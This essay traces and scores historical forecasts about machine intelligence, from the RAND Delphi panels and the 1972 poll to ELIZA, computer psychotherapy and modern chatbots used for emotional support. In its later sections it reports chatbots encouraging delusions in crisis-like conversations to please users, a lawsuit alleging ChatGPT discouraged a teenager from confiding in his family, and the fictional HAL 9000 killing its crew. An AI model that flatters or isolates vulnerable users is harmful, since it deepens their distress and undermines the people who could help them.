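Chess mattered most because many researchers thought it contained the essence of intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, recalled that the young scientists of the 1950s and 1960s expected a great chess program to reveal "the core of human intellectual behavior". These scientists believed that a few principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour and that chess was as good a place as any to find them. Feigenbaum and McCorduck add that the scientists could have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional. Turing had been less sure that chess was the place to start,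 and recommended trying both an abstract activity such as chess and a machine with good sense organs that would learn English like a child.

Chess was also a practical choice because computers were hard to connect to the world, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks explains in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*. In the early 1960s, a researcher who wanted a computer to process a picture had to photograph the scene, make a print, fix it to a rotating drum and scan it with a single light sensor. Chess moves, algebra and typed puzzles needed only a keyboard and a printer. Researchers worked on what their machines could handle, and it was easy to mistake progress on those problems for progress on intelligence in general. Deep Blue finally won by examining enormous numbers of positions, and it could only play chess.

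The small memory of early computers was from the start a reason to doubt predictions of machine intelligence. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the early 1950s, had 73,728 bits. Armstrong and colleagues note that anyone who expected intelligence from such machines was assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary, though they call this assumption "not obviously wrong" at the time.

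### Licklider and Shannon

Some well-placed people were more careful about dates. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), J.C.R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone until 1980. He allowed five years to develop a partnership between people and computers, and guessed that it would then last fifteen years, though he said it might be "10 or 500". His range for the end of the partnership therefore runs from 1975 to 2465. That range will almost certainly turn out to be right, but it would have been useless to anyone making plans. His main advice, to build computers that help people think, did not depend on the date.

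Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, helped organise the Dartmouth meeting. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, he called machine translation "mediocre", though perhaps good enough to convey the general idea. He thought first-rate translation would require computers to have "some primitive notion, at least, of the meaning of what they are translating", and that this might "take some time and significant innovation". Fairly fluent translation arrived 53 years later, after Google adopted neural networks. Shannon also warned, correctly, against expecting spectacular results from simulated nerve nets "within the next decade or two". He thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He gave no years, so these predictions have no lateness ratio, but he judged what would be difficult better than Simon or Minsky did.

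Optimistic predictions that gave no date were hard to prove wrong. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "how long do we have to wait?"

### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

The RAND Corporation had hired Dreyfus to assess its AI research. According to Brey (2001), Newell and Simon criticised the resulting report vigorously, and RAND released it over their objections in 1965. In it, Dreyfus wrote that researchers repeatedly had an early success, made large claims, and then met unexpected difficulties. Newell and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on translation research without getting good translations. The computer scientist Herbert Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert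 doubted machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but machines did not do so in that time.

Dreyfus's explanation was that people rely on three abilities that programs lacked. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece, because things at the edge of attention still guide where the player looks. Someone solving a problem can tell its essential features from incidental ones. And people can leave a meaning vague until they need to settle it. Language requires this last ability because a word's meaning depends on its context, and the context depends on the meanings of the words. A program that needed the exact meanings of all the other words before it could settle one could never settle any of them.

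He concluded that natural language was "totally intractable" for digital computers and chess largely so, and that for intelligent machines in general "the boundary is near". Further progress on language would need a different kind of computer, with the human brain as the only existing model. (His argument that intelligence needs a body came later.)

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 2* (2013), call Dreyfus's criticisms "astoundingly prescient" and say that he was often right for the right reasons. They fault him for pushing his conclusions to extremes and for not foreseeing that researchers would find new methods. Simon's supporters disputed Dreyfus's account of events as well as his philosophy. A draft reply by the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, has a chapter on whether Simon hid his difficulties.

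Muehlhauser suggests a more charitable reading, that Dreyfus used "digital computer" loosely to mean a computer running hand-written rules. That would make him largely right, since the programs that eventually mastered conversation learned from examples. But Dreyfus wrote that the digital computer "by definition lacks this ambiguity tolerance", which is a claim about the machine as well as its programming. Language models run on digital computers, so the claim as he worded it was wrong. Someone who followed his advice in 1965 would have made better forecasts about conversation than Simon's followers for about half a century, but would have had no reason to expect ChatGPT.

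## Expert panels and surveys, 1964 to 1973

The best-remembered forecasts came from individuals, but organisers of expert panels usually publish every answer, not just the memorable ones. Between 1964 and 1973, researchers asked three groups of specialists when machines would translate, do housework, take dictation or match an adult's intelligence. Most of the dates were much too early. The exception was a 1972 poll on human-level machines, whose typical answer was close to right.

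### RAND's translators, household robots and high-IQ machine

For RAND's 1964 Delphi study, Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. More than half of the 82 had ties to RAND (35 members and 7 consultants). The organisers set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. On average, 14 or 15 people completed each one, so the robot forecasts came from roughly fifteen people, not 82. Some answers came from volunteers on other panels, and the organisers admitted that their panellists could not be equally competent on every question.

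Four items concern humanlike work. The science panel gave a date for "automated language translators", and the automation panel gave one for an "automatic language translator" with "correct grammar". The automation panel also dated the "widespread use of robot services, for refuse collection, as household slaves, as sewer inspectors", and "a machine which comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". To "comprehend" a test, the machine only had to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams.

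The median date for the IQ machine was 1990. For the other three items, Gordon and Helmer showed the medians only as peaks on bar charts. In a later chart of the results, the medians are 1972 for translators, 1978 for translators with correct grammar and 1988 for robot services.

These dates can be checked roughly, because the original charts list events in order of their median dates and the text gives dates for some neighbouring events. Translators come after new ultra-light building materials (1971) and before reliable weather forecasts (1975). Grammatical translators come between the tracking of all aircraft (1974) and automatic decision-making by managers (1979). Robot services come between those decisions and the IQ machine, a range of eleven years. The later chart's dates all fit these ranges, but this check cannot confirm the exact years.

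The organisers first used a far more ambitious item, "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth". The panel's median date for that was in the twenty-first century, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". When the organisers replaced it with the IQ item, the median moved to 1995, with the middle half of the answers between 1985 and 2025. After they explained what "comprehend" meant, the median moved to 1990, with a range of 1984 to 2000.

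Gordon and Helmer offered this as an example of clearer wording producing agreement. But the new wording also described a much easier task, since a machine can score 150 on a test without being the most significant intelligence on earth. That change is enough to explain the first shift. Sackman, who examined about 150 Delphi studies, suspected that the method often produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Such suggestion may explain some of the last shift, from 1995 to 1990.

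### Translation and the ALPAC report

A review of translation research soon cast doubt on the translation forecasts. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) carried out the review for the US agencies that funded the research. John Pierce, the Bell Labs director who had asked Minsky how long he would have to wait, chaired the committee. In 1966, two years after the RAND study, it reported that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text, and none is in immediate prospect". It counted only useful translations produced without human editing, and it found human translators faster, more accurate and cheaper. According to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes, the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

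It is unclear whether the cancellation explains the automation panel's error, because nobody can tell how much research money its members had assumed. RAND's weapons panel gave separate dates for normal development and for a crash programme, and expected a crash programme to cut the wait at least in half for most of the weapons. The automation panel did not separate its dates this way. If its members expected generous funding, they could fairly complain that the conditions of their forecast had changed.

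Money was probably not the main obstacle, though. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects". Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, blamed the assumption that a machine could translate a text without understanding its subject. He used an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse to let some women demonstrate because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution. A reader knows that the first "they" means the councilmen and the second means the women. French has different words for "they" depending on whether the group is men or women, so a program translating into French has to identify which group is meant.

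Michie concluded that programs could translate only if they had a large store of knowledge about the world. He was right about the difficulty but expected a different solution. The neural networks that made translation fairly fluent in 2016 learned from enormous numbers of translated sentences, without anyone having to write down facts about the world for them.

The accuracy of the 1972 forecast for "automated language translators" depends on what the panels meant by the term. The US Air Force used a program called Systran from 1970 to produce rough translations of Russian technical documents. If that counts, the translators arrived slightly before the forecast date. But most people would expect such translators to handle any text they had, and the first free translator on the web arrived only in 1997.

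The forecast of correct grammar can also be read narrowly. From 1977, a Canadian program called METEO translated official weather forecasts from English into French. Weather forecasts use few words and repeat the same sentence patterns, so METEO could do well without solving the general problem. The panel's date of 1978 was almost exactly right for a restricted subject like this, but 38 years too early for everyday text. The broad readings of both items are fairer because neither mentions a restricted subject, but an engineer on the panel could have been thinking of something like METEO.

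*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short article on RAND's website, lists automated translators among the study's predictions that came true. Such programs do exist. But the article counts the panel's population forecast as wrong because the world had nearly reached 8 billion people about 80 years before the date in the study. The translation forecast also missed its date, so it was wrong by the same standard.

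### Household robots: 1988 or 2100?

The robot item covers several jobs. The forecast is better marked unfulfilled, because robot vacuum cleaners, which became common in the 2010s, do only a small part of a servant's work. A generous scorer could accept them as "household slaves", which gives a ratio between 1.9 and 2.3.

Gordon and Helmer also described the future at three dates. Their sketch of 2000 includes "many menial robot services" and high-IQ machines, but household robots appear only in the sketch of 2100, alongside newspapers printed at home and fully automated highways. The 2100 list could include any development with a median date no later than 2100, so household robots, expected in 1988, technically qualify. Their placement is still odd, because the organisers had put other developments expected by 2000 into the earlier sketches.

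The panelists may have treated the item as two separate forecasts, expecting robots to collect refuse and inspect sewers well before they entered the home. If so, the panel's date of 1988 may apply mainly to the simpler jobs, and it is too early to tell whether the forecast for household robots was wrong. Measured against 2100, the ratio is 0.46 as of 2026.

The better date to score is 1988, because the panel gave it in answer to an item that explicitly named household work. The organisers wrote the sketch of 2100 themselves, and they said they meant it "not as a prediction" but as a record of what thoughtful people found conceivable by then. The sketch is a good reason to treat the 1988 score with some caution, but it doesn't make the forecast accurate.

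The study's automation panel took the prospect seriously enough to consider a law protecting household and service jobs from automation, but judged it undesirable, ineffective and unlikely. Gordon and Helmer were more worried. They thought robots would take over many menial services and leave large parts of the population without suitable work, so society might have to protect some services from automation and give them higher status.

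### The IQ machine and the panel's confidence

The IQ forecast had some basis in 1964. That year David Bobrow, a student at MIT, completed a program that solved school algebra problems written in English, which Michie cites as an early success in giving a program some grasp of its subject. But Bobrow's program could handle only one of the many kinds of question on an IQ test.

In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT verbal questions from a standard adult intelligence test and estimated its verbal IQ at 155. ChatGPT's training text may have included similar questions, an advantage that people taking the test are not supposed to have. The panel's definition allows this because it requires only correct responses. If the machine must also answer questions with diagrams, the arrival date is later, but even December 2026 would raise the ratio only from 2.3 to 2.4.

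The table counts from 1964, when the panels gave their last answers.

| Forecast | Median date | What happened | Calculation | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated translators, for everyday text | 1972 | 1997 | 33 / 8 | 4.1 |
| Automated translators, for specialists | 1972 | 1970 | 6 / 8 | 0.75 |
| Correct grammar, for everyday text | 1978 | 2016 | 52 / 14 | 3.7 |
| Correct grammar, for weather forecasts | 1978 | 1977 | 13 / 14 | 0.93 |
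| Widespread robot services, including housework | 1988 | unfulfilled | 62 / 24 so far | above 2.5 |
| Score above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 2023 (verbal questions) | 59 / 26 | 2.3 |

The study's panels usually placed their date for 90 per cent confidence about 1.8 times as far away as their date for even odds. If they did so here, they were 90 per cent confident of translators by 1978, grammatical translators by 1989, robot services by 2007 and the IQ machine by 2011. On broad readings of the predictions, none of the four had arrived by its date.

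Disagreement within the panels would not have helped a reader much either. Across the study, the most cautious quarter of answers usually started about 1.7 times as far in the future as the median answer. The broad readings all have ratios well above 1.7.

The panels expected translation first, then robots, then the high-IQ machine two years after the robots. Translation did come first, but a program passed the verbal IQ threshold when there were still no general household robots. The two-year gap means little, because the middle half of the IQ answers covered sixteen years. The automation panel effectively expected robot servants and high-IQ machines at about the same time.

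The study's experts expected machine translators ten to sixteen years before robot services, so they did not generally expect physical abilities to come before language either. Perhaps they shared the assumption, which Michie criticised, that translation is clerical work with a dictionary and a grammar book. If so, they underestimated how much a translator has to understand.

### A 1972 poll on adult human intelligence

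Eight years after the RAND study, computer scientists were more cautious about human-level machines. In a 1972 poll, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. Michie published their answers as a graph. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) presents them in a table, which Muehlhauser reproduces.

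| Expected wait | Years | Share of respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | by 1992 | 27% | wrong |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992–2022 | 32% | just right if ChatGPT counts |
| More than 50 years | after 2022 | 42% | right so far if ChatGPT does not count |

The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. The middle respondent falls in the group that expected a wait of 20 to 50 years. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, at the end of that period. A stricter scorer would say that no machine had reached the adult human level by December 2026, but with 2022 as the predicted date, the ratio would still be only 54/50, or 1.08 so far. That is within the tolerance for a correct forecast, but will not be for much longer. Simon's forecast of machines that could do any work a person can do had a ratio above 3.3.

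The comparison somewhat favors the poll, because a thirty-year window is easier to hit than a single year and "more than 50 years" has no end. Muehlhauser notes that the respondents don't seem to have said how confident they were. Little is known about how the poll worked, and it isn't clear that Michie ran it, according to *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. Also according to the summary, almost all respondents expected to wait more than twenty years. That is hard to reconcile with 27 per cent choosing twenty years or less, unless most of them chose exactly twenty years.

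Still, almost three quarters of the poll's respondents expected human-level machines to take longer than a decade or two, which is good evidence that not everyone in the field expected them sooner. Muehlhauser's reading of several histories of AI also suggests that most researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was by the early to middle 1970s.

The poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought it negligible. Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents expected machine intelligence to enrich human intellectual and cultural life.

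Michie's own article explains why predictions about robots deserved at least as much caution as those about thinking machines. He wrote that everybody is a grandmaster at finding their way around and using their hands, because they have practised for most of their waking lives. They don't notice the skill, so they assume the task is simple. He recommended a spell of robotics research to correct that assumption.

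He compared guiding a spacecraft to the Moon with sending a robot to the tobacconist. Apollo's onboard computer could help with the first because a few equations described everything it had to deal with. The robot would have a harder job, since it might find the stairs blocked or the front door locked. Housework remained unsolved in 2026 for much the same reason. At least one leading researcher had therefore explained the problem fifteen years before the RAND panel's robots were due.

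### Talking typewriters and robot tutors

Firschein and colleagues asked about products instead of intelligence in general, which makes their forecasts easier to score. The four researchers, from Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, came up with 21 products that AI might make possible. They tried the list on a workshop of engineers, who played consultants to an imaginary company choosing what to sell. Then 41 AI specialists took part in a three-round Delphi study that took each of them about five hours.

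The specialists estimated when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would go on sale. The team's 1974 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum gives only the prototype dates. The specialists expected prototypes of all nine products it describes by the mid-1980s. Workshop participants had also thought that all nine would probably be available within fifteen years. Besides the talking and robotic machines, the nine included an automatic medical diagnostician, computer-controlled artificial organs and a machine that could learn to play any game as a person would. Another idea was a machine joined to an animal's brain and eyes.

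| Product | Prototype expected | What happened | Calculation | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking typewriter | mid-1980s | 1997, or 2016 for human accuracy | 24 / 13 or 43 / 13 | 1.8 or 3.3 |
| Voice-response order taker | about 1980 | 1996 or 2015 | 23 / 7 or 42 / 7 | 3.3 or 6.0 |
| Robot tutor | early 1980s | 2023, if a chatbot counts | 50 / 10 | 5.0 |
| Industrial robot with vision | about 1980 | about 1980, for limited tasks | 7 / 7 | about 1 |

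The calculations start in 1973 and use the later end of each vague date, so "mid-1980s" becomes 1986 and "early 1980s" becomes 1983. Some outcomes are products, which usually appear after the first prototype, so these ratios may be somewhat too high.

The talking typewriter was supposed to type ordinary speech at full speed, with no more errors than a human typist. In 1974 a machine could reliably recognise only 50 to 100 words, spoken one at a time. In the mid-1980s IBM built Tangora, a voice-operated typewriter with a vocabulary of about 20,000 words, but it does not meet the description because speakers had to pause after each word. Dragon's 1997 program did not require pauses, and in 2016 a system built by Microsoft's researchers matched the accuracy of professional transcribers on telephone conversations. The 2016 date fits the original wording better, because the typewriter was supposed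 to be as accurate as a person.

The order taker would answer spoken questions about goods, look them up in a catalogue and compile an order. According to IEEE Spectrum, engineers could already have built one that handled about 500 items, and the specialists were forecasting a more capable one. In 1996 the brokerage Charles Schwab let callers ask aloud for share prices, which matches the question-answering part of the forecast but not the ordering. In 2015 Amazon let owners of its Echo speaker reorder goods by voice, which matches the forecast much better. By either date, the specialists had badly underestimated the time needed.

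The robot tutor needed no body, despite its name. It was supposed to converse almost as well as a human teacher, notice what a student had misunderstood, adapt the lessons and read students' bodily signals. Khan Academy, an educational charity, began testing a tutor based on GPT-4 in 2023. It could discuss most school subjects, but it did not read bodily signals, and whether it came near the level of a good teacher is debatable. A strict scorer would therefore mark the forecast unfulfilled, with a ratio above 5.3.

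The forecast for the industrial robot was the most accurate. It described a robot that would inspect and assemble products using sight and touch. General Motors had already demonstrated a laboratory system that lined up a wheel with its studs, and by about 1980 the company also had a robot that used a camera to find parts on a moving belt and pick them up. That robot satisfies the forecast of a prototype with "eye–hand coordination skills", but not the fuller description, which called for a robot that could work in a wide variety of factories.

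The specialists were right about robots in the controlled surroundings of a factory and much too optimistic about machines that talk. But the robot forecast was the least ambitious one, because laboratories had already demonstrated most of what it required.

The team understood why language was hard. In IEEE Spectrum they described a car running over a toy in a driveway, followed by complaints that "it" was your fault, "it" shouldn't have been there, and "it" had to be repaved. A person sees at once that "it" keeps changing its meaning and that the last "it" is not the toy. The team wrote that a computer must know the structure of the language, and often the meaning, even to separate speech into words. They admitted that programs could do this only with small vocabularies and narrow subjects. Yet the specialists' predictions implied that the problem would be solved in little more than a decade.

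The team also knew that forecasters tend to overestimate how much will happen soon and underestimate how much will happen later. Some specialists on the panel disliked the questionnaire and answered half-heartedly. Most panelists rated their own expertise as moderate, which the team attributed to experts underrating themselves and novices overrating themselves, so the ratings were little help in deciding whose answers to give more weight.

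One of their expectations had no date but has proved more accurate than their timetable. They thought some of the machines might provide conversation, companionship and even "physical gratification", and that people might then have less direct contact with one another. In 1974 they suggested that behavioural scientists and mental health workers take an interest. By 2025, about half of American teenagers in one survey were using an AI companion at least a few times a month.

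## The computer psychotherapist, forecast in 1966

When Firschein's team suggested in 1974 that machines might provide companionship, people had been confiding in a computer program for about eight years. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program, ELIZA, between 1964 and 1966. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues proposed treating hospital patients with a similar program but, unlike the RAND panels, did not predict when this would happen.

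### How ELIZA worked

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that looked for keywords and rearranged the user's own words around them. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", the program recognised "you" as a keyword and tried the patterns stored under that word until one fitted. The pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each zero stands for any number of words, divided the sentence into "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A reply rule attached to the pattern put only the third part, "hate", into a fixed frame, which produced "What makes you think I hate you". The program had no information about what "hate" means and would have put any other verb into the same frame.

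Some keywords outranked others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" ranked above "I", so ELIZA could ask who in particular the user was thinking of. If a sentence contained no keyword, the program gave a stock reply such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier. In the published sample conversation, the user mentions that her boyfriend made her come to the session, and much later answers a question with only "Bullies". ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come to the session. The program produced this apparent insight by reusing the earlier remark, which it had stored because it contained "my", when it found no rule for "bullies".

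Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can pretend to know "almost nothing of the real world". If someone mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", they will assume that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. The role excused ELIZA's ignorance, much as PARRY's paranoia and Eugene Goostman's persona as a foreign teenager writing in English excused their odd answers. ELIZA was also meant for more than therapy. Each kind of conversation had its own script of rules, which anyone could replace, and *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum never intended to build a chatbot.

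Users often took ELIZA more seriously than Weizenbaum expected. Some were very hard to convince that it was not human. EMHIC Global repeats the well-known story that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could be alone with the program. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes his 1976 conclusion that even a short exposure could produce delusional thinking in "quite normal people". These are anecdotes, and nobody counted how many users reacted this way or tested ELIZA on patients. They do show that a very simple program could draw out private feelings.

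### "Several hundred patients an hour"

*A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) appeared a month after Weizenbaum's article. It proposed that "several hundred patients an hour could be handled by a computer system" designed for the purpose. The estimate relied on time-sharing, a new technique that let one large computer serve many people at separate typewriters, while each seemed to be the only user. The system was intended for hospitals and psychiatric centres that were short of therapists. The human therapist would help design and run it and "would not be replaced", but would no longer have to treat patients one at a time.

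People who quote the figure usually leave out two conditions. The program needed more work before any clinic could use it, and the proposal applied only if the method proved beneficial. Because the forecast is conditional and gives no date, it has no lateness ratio. A scorer can check only whether it was right about what computers could do if the treatment worked.

The astronomer Carl Sagan took up the idea in an essay for *Natural History* in January 1975, which Computers and People (1975) reprinted that May. Sagan printed the sample conversation and called ELIZA's reply to "bullies" astonishing, "one is very tempted to say perceptive", but noted that it was preprogrammed. He thought no such program was yet good enough for psychiatric use. But he could "imagine the development of a network of computer psychotherapeutic terminals", like rows of large telephone booths, where people would pay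 a few dollars a session to talk to an "attentive, tested, and largely non-directive psychotherapist". He thought the biggest remaining problem was probably keeping the conversations confidential.

Sagan gave no year either, so what he imagined can't be scored by date. Later in the essay he wrote that a major effort "over the next decade" could produce much more sophisticated programs, but he meant machine intelligence in general, and only if someone funded the work. His "I can imagine" is an even weaker commitment than Colby's proposal.

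### Weizenbaum's moral objections and his predictions

Weizenbaum replied to the enthusiasts in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He was shocked that a psychiatrist would hand part of the work to a program like ELIZA, and he thought the idea revealed more about that psychiatrist's low view of the profession than about computers.

The computer scientist Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduces the argument to three steps: it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore experience that no language can describe; and it is therefore wrong to give computers work that requires understanding and empathy. The first step is a moral principle, which no later invention could refute, and only the second is a claim about what machines will be able to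 do. Buchanan found the principle hard to apply, since people sometimes want to be anonymous, for example when they vote.

In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum objected to computer psychotherapy on moral grounds, whether or not it worked. He pointed out that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but does terrible harm. He feared that patients of a computer would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that this image of human beings would do too much harm to the whole culture. Colby, also concerned about dehumanisation, had reached the opposite conclusion in 1967. He thought that herding thousands of patients into understaffed hospitals was already dehumanising, and that computers might give some of them more individual attention.

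Weizenbaum's predictions were more careful than his reputation suggests. He wrote that he could see "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence computers might attain, but he expected that intelligence to remain alien in some human affairs, because a computer would not grow up among people as a child does. This prediction is hard to disprove, because language models have never been children or patients, but they do learn from human writing, a kind of upbringing he did not consider.

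He also held that no general solution to understanding language was possible, even for people, because people understand words only within shared contexts and share those contexts only in part. This claim was too loose to be much use as a forecast. A reader in 1976 could have taken it to mean that no program would ever converse on whatever subject a user chose, which ChatGPT did in 2022. But if people lack a general solution too, a chatbot could converse as well as a person without contradicting Weizenbaum.

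Weizenbaum's predictions about speech recognition are easier to check. *And finally …*, a set of lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, lists his claims that such a system might cost too much even for a large hospital, that the Navy might use it to control ships, and that it would help people monitor telephone calls. He was wrong about the cost, since home computers could take dictation by 1997 and phones did it for free in the 2010s. His prediction about surveillance was right. In 1975 *The New York Times* had reported that the US National Security Agency intercepted nearly all cable and telex traffic leaving the country and sorted it by computer. Weizenbaum reasoned that telephone calls had escaped this treatment only because computers couldn't yet recognise speech. In 2015 The Intercept reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the agency was turning calls into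 searchable text.

### Woebot and Therabot

Colby kept working on computer therapy. Around 1990 he and his son began selling a program called *Overcoming Depression*. The US Navy and the Department of Veterans Affairs used it, but it did not become a routine treatment.

The closest commercial successor was Woebot, a phone app that the psychologist Alison Darcy launched in 2017. Its staff wrote the replies in advance, which made it more like ELIZA than ChatGPT in that respect. It taught cognitive behavioural therapy, which trains people to question unhelpful thoughts. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) studied 70 students and other young adults for two weeks, giving half of them Woebot and the other half an electronic book about depression. Depression fell more in the Woebot group, with an effect size of 0.44, but anxiety did not fall more. An effect size is the difference between two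 groups divided by the typical spread of scores, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

About 1.5 million people had used Woebot when the company closed the app on 30 June 2025. Darcy told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the US drug regulator's requirements. The regulator also had no settled way to assess the newer language models the company wanted to use. Woebot's closure is therefore poor evidence that people didn't want computer therapy. Many people were by then getting something similar from general chatbots, which didn't need the regulator's approval because their makers did not market them as treatment.

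Therabot produced stronger results. Researchers at Dartmouth College built it on a language model and trained it on conversations written by experts. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) covers 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks, put the other 104 on a waiting list, and measured symptoms after four and eight weeks. Effect sizes were 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorder symptoms. Participants used the program for more than six hours on average.

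The comparison with a waiting list probably makes Therabot look more effective than it is, because people who are waiting know they are getting no treatment. The trial can't show whether Therabot is as good as a therapist, or better than an ordinary chatbot. Staff read the conversations, and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something unsuitable that Therabot had written. Colby proposed a similar arrangement, in which people supervise a machine that treats many patients. His forecast was conditional on the method proving beneficial, and the trial, 59 years later, is evidence that it can be.

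Participants rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist. This is some evidence against Weizenbaum's fear that patients would feel like objects, but the researchers did not ask participants directly whether they felt that way. Someone who shares his view could also argue that a strong bond with a machine is part of the problem.

### Confiding in general chatbots at home

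The early forecasters were right that many people would want this. McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 13 per cent had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Of those, 93 per cent considered the advice helpful, though people often like advice that doesn't help them. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that, of about 2,000 British adults surveyed, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. The Pew Research Center reported in February 2026 that 12 per cent of American teenagers had turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice. The British figure is higher partly because it includes ordinary socialising.

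Colby's forecast of several hundred patients an hour was far too low. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9 per cent of messages, when users were sending about 2.5 billion a day. That is roughly 2 million such messages an hour. Even if each person sent fifty of them in that hour, 40,000 people would be talking about their personal lives on ChatGPT alone.

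Anyone who had watched people use ELIZA could also have foreseen that users would become attached to chatbots. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers.

Sagan came closest to describing how people would use such a service, but the details differ.

| Sagan's picture in 1975 | General chatbots by December 2026 |
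|---|---|
| Terminals in public booths | Phones and computers, mostly at home |
| A few dollars a session | Free, or about $20 a month |
| A tested psychotherapist | General programs, few of them tested as treatment |
| Largely non-directive | They readily give advice |
| Confidentiality still to be worked out | No legal privilege like a therapist's |

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that a court could make the company hand over users' most personal conversations.

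Neither Colby nor Sagan foresaw that most people would confide in a general-purpose program, with no therapist involved. The lack of a therapist matters most when a user is in danger. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time, more people at risk per staff member than any clinic has ever had. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT made anyone worse.

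Some families say that chatbots made things worse. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. In January 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle a similar suit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy. Such cases cannot show how often chatbots cause harm, or whether a particular death would have happened anyway.

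Moore and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots messages typical of people in a mental health crisis and found that the chatbots sometimes encouraged delusions, probably because their makers had trained them to please users. Weizenbaum, by contrast, hoped in 1966 for a better ELIZA that would remember what users told it and notice when they contradicted themselves, and he thought that conversations with it "would often turn into arguments".

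The evidence on loneliness is less clear. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in 2025, the heaviest users among 981 participants ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round.

In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, and barred licensed therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions or talk to clients in their place. This is close to what Weizenbaum wanted. But the law covers only services that present themselves as therapy, so people in Illinois can still confide in ChatGPT.

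## Talking assistants on film and on sale: HAL 9000, the Knowledge Navigator and the chatbots of 2016

Two years after Weizenbaum published his article on ELIZA, Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) showed a computer that could hold a real conversation. HAL 9000 runs a spaceship, plays chess with one astronaut, admires another's drawings and eventually kills most of the crew. It communicates mainly by voice, as does the assistant in Apple's 1987 video *Knowledge Navigator*. In 2016, technology companies promised chatbots that would do something similar in text.

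### How seriously to take a film

Kubrick and his co-writer, the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, wanted expert advice. *We are badly in need of a mad computer expert*, from Cinephilia & Beyond, takes its title from Kubrick's plea to a colleague in September 1965. Kubrick consulted IBM, and his advisers included Marvin Minsky and I.J. Good.

What Minsky told Kubrick is uncertain. In a 2011 interview, Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, Minsky recalled saying that computers would speak clearly by 2001 but probably wouldn't understand much of what they said, which would have been an excellent forecast. But Stork, a computer scientist who talked with Minsky for hours around 1999, writes that Minsky had expected "rapid and broad progress" in making computers speak, reason and have common sense. Stork's version fits better with Minsky's published 1967 forecast, and Minsky was recalling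 a conversation from some 45 years earlier.

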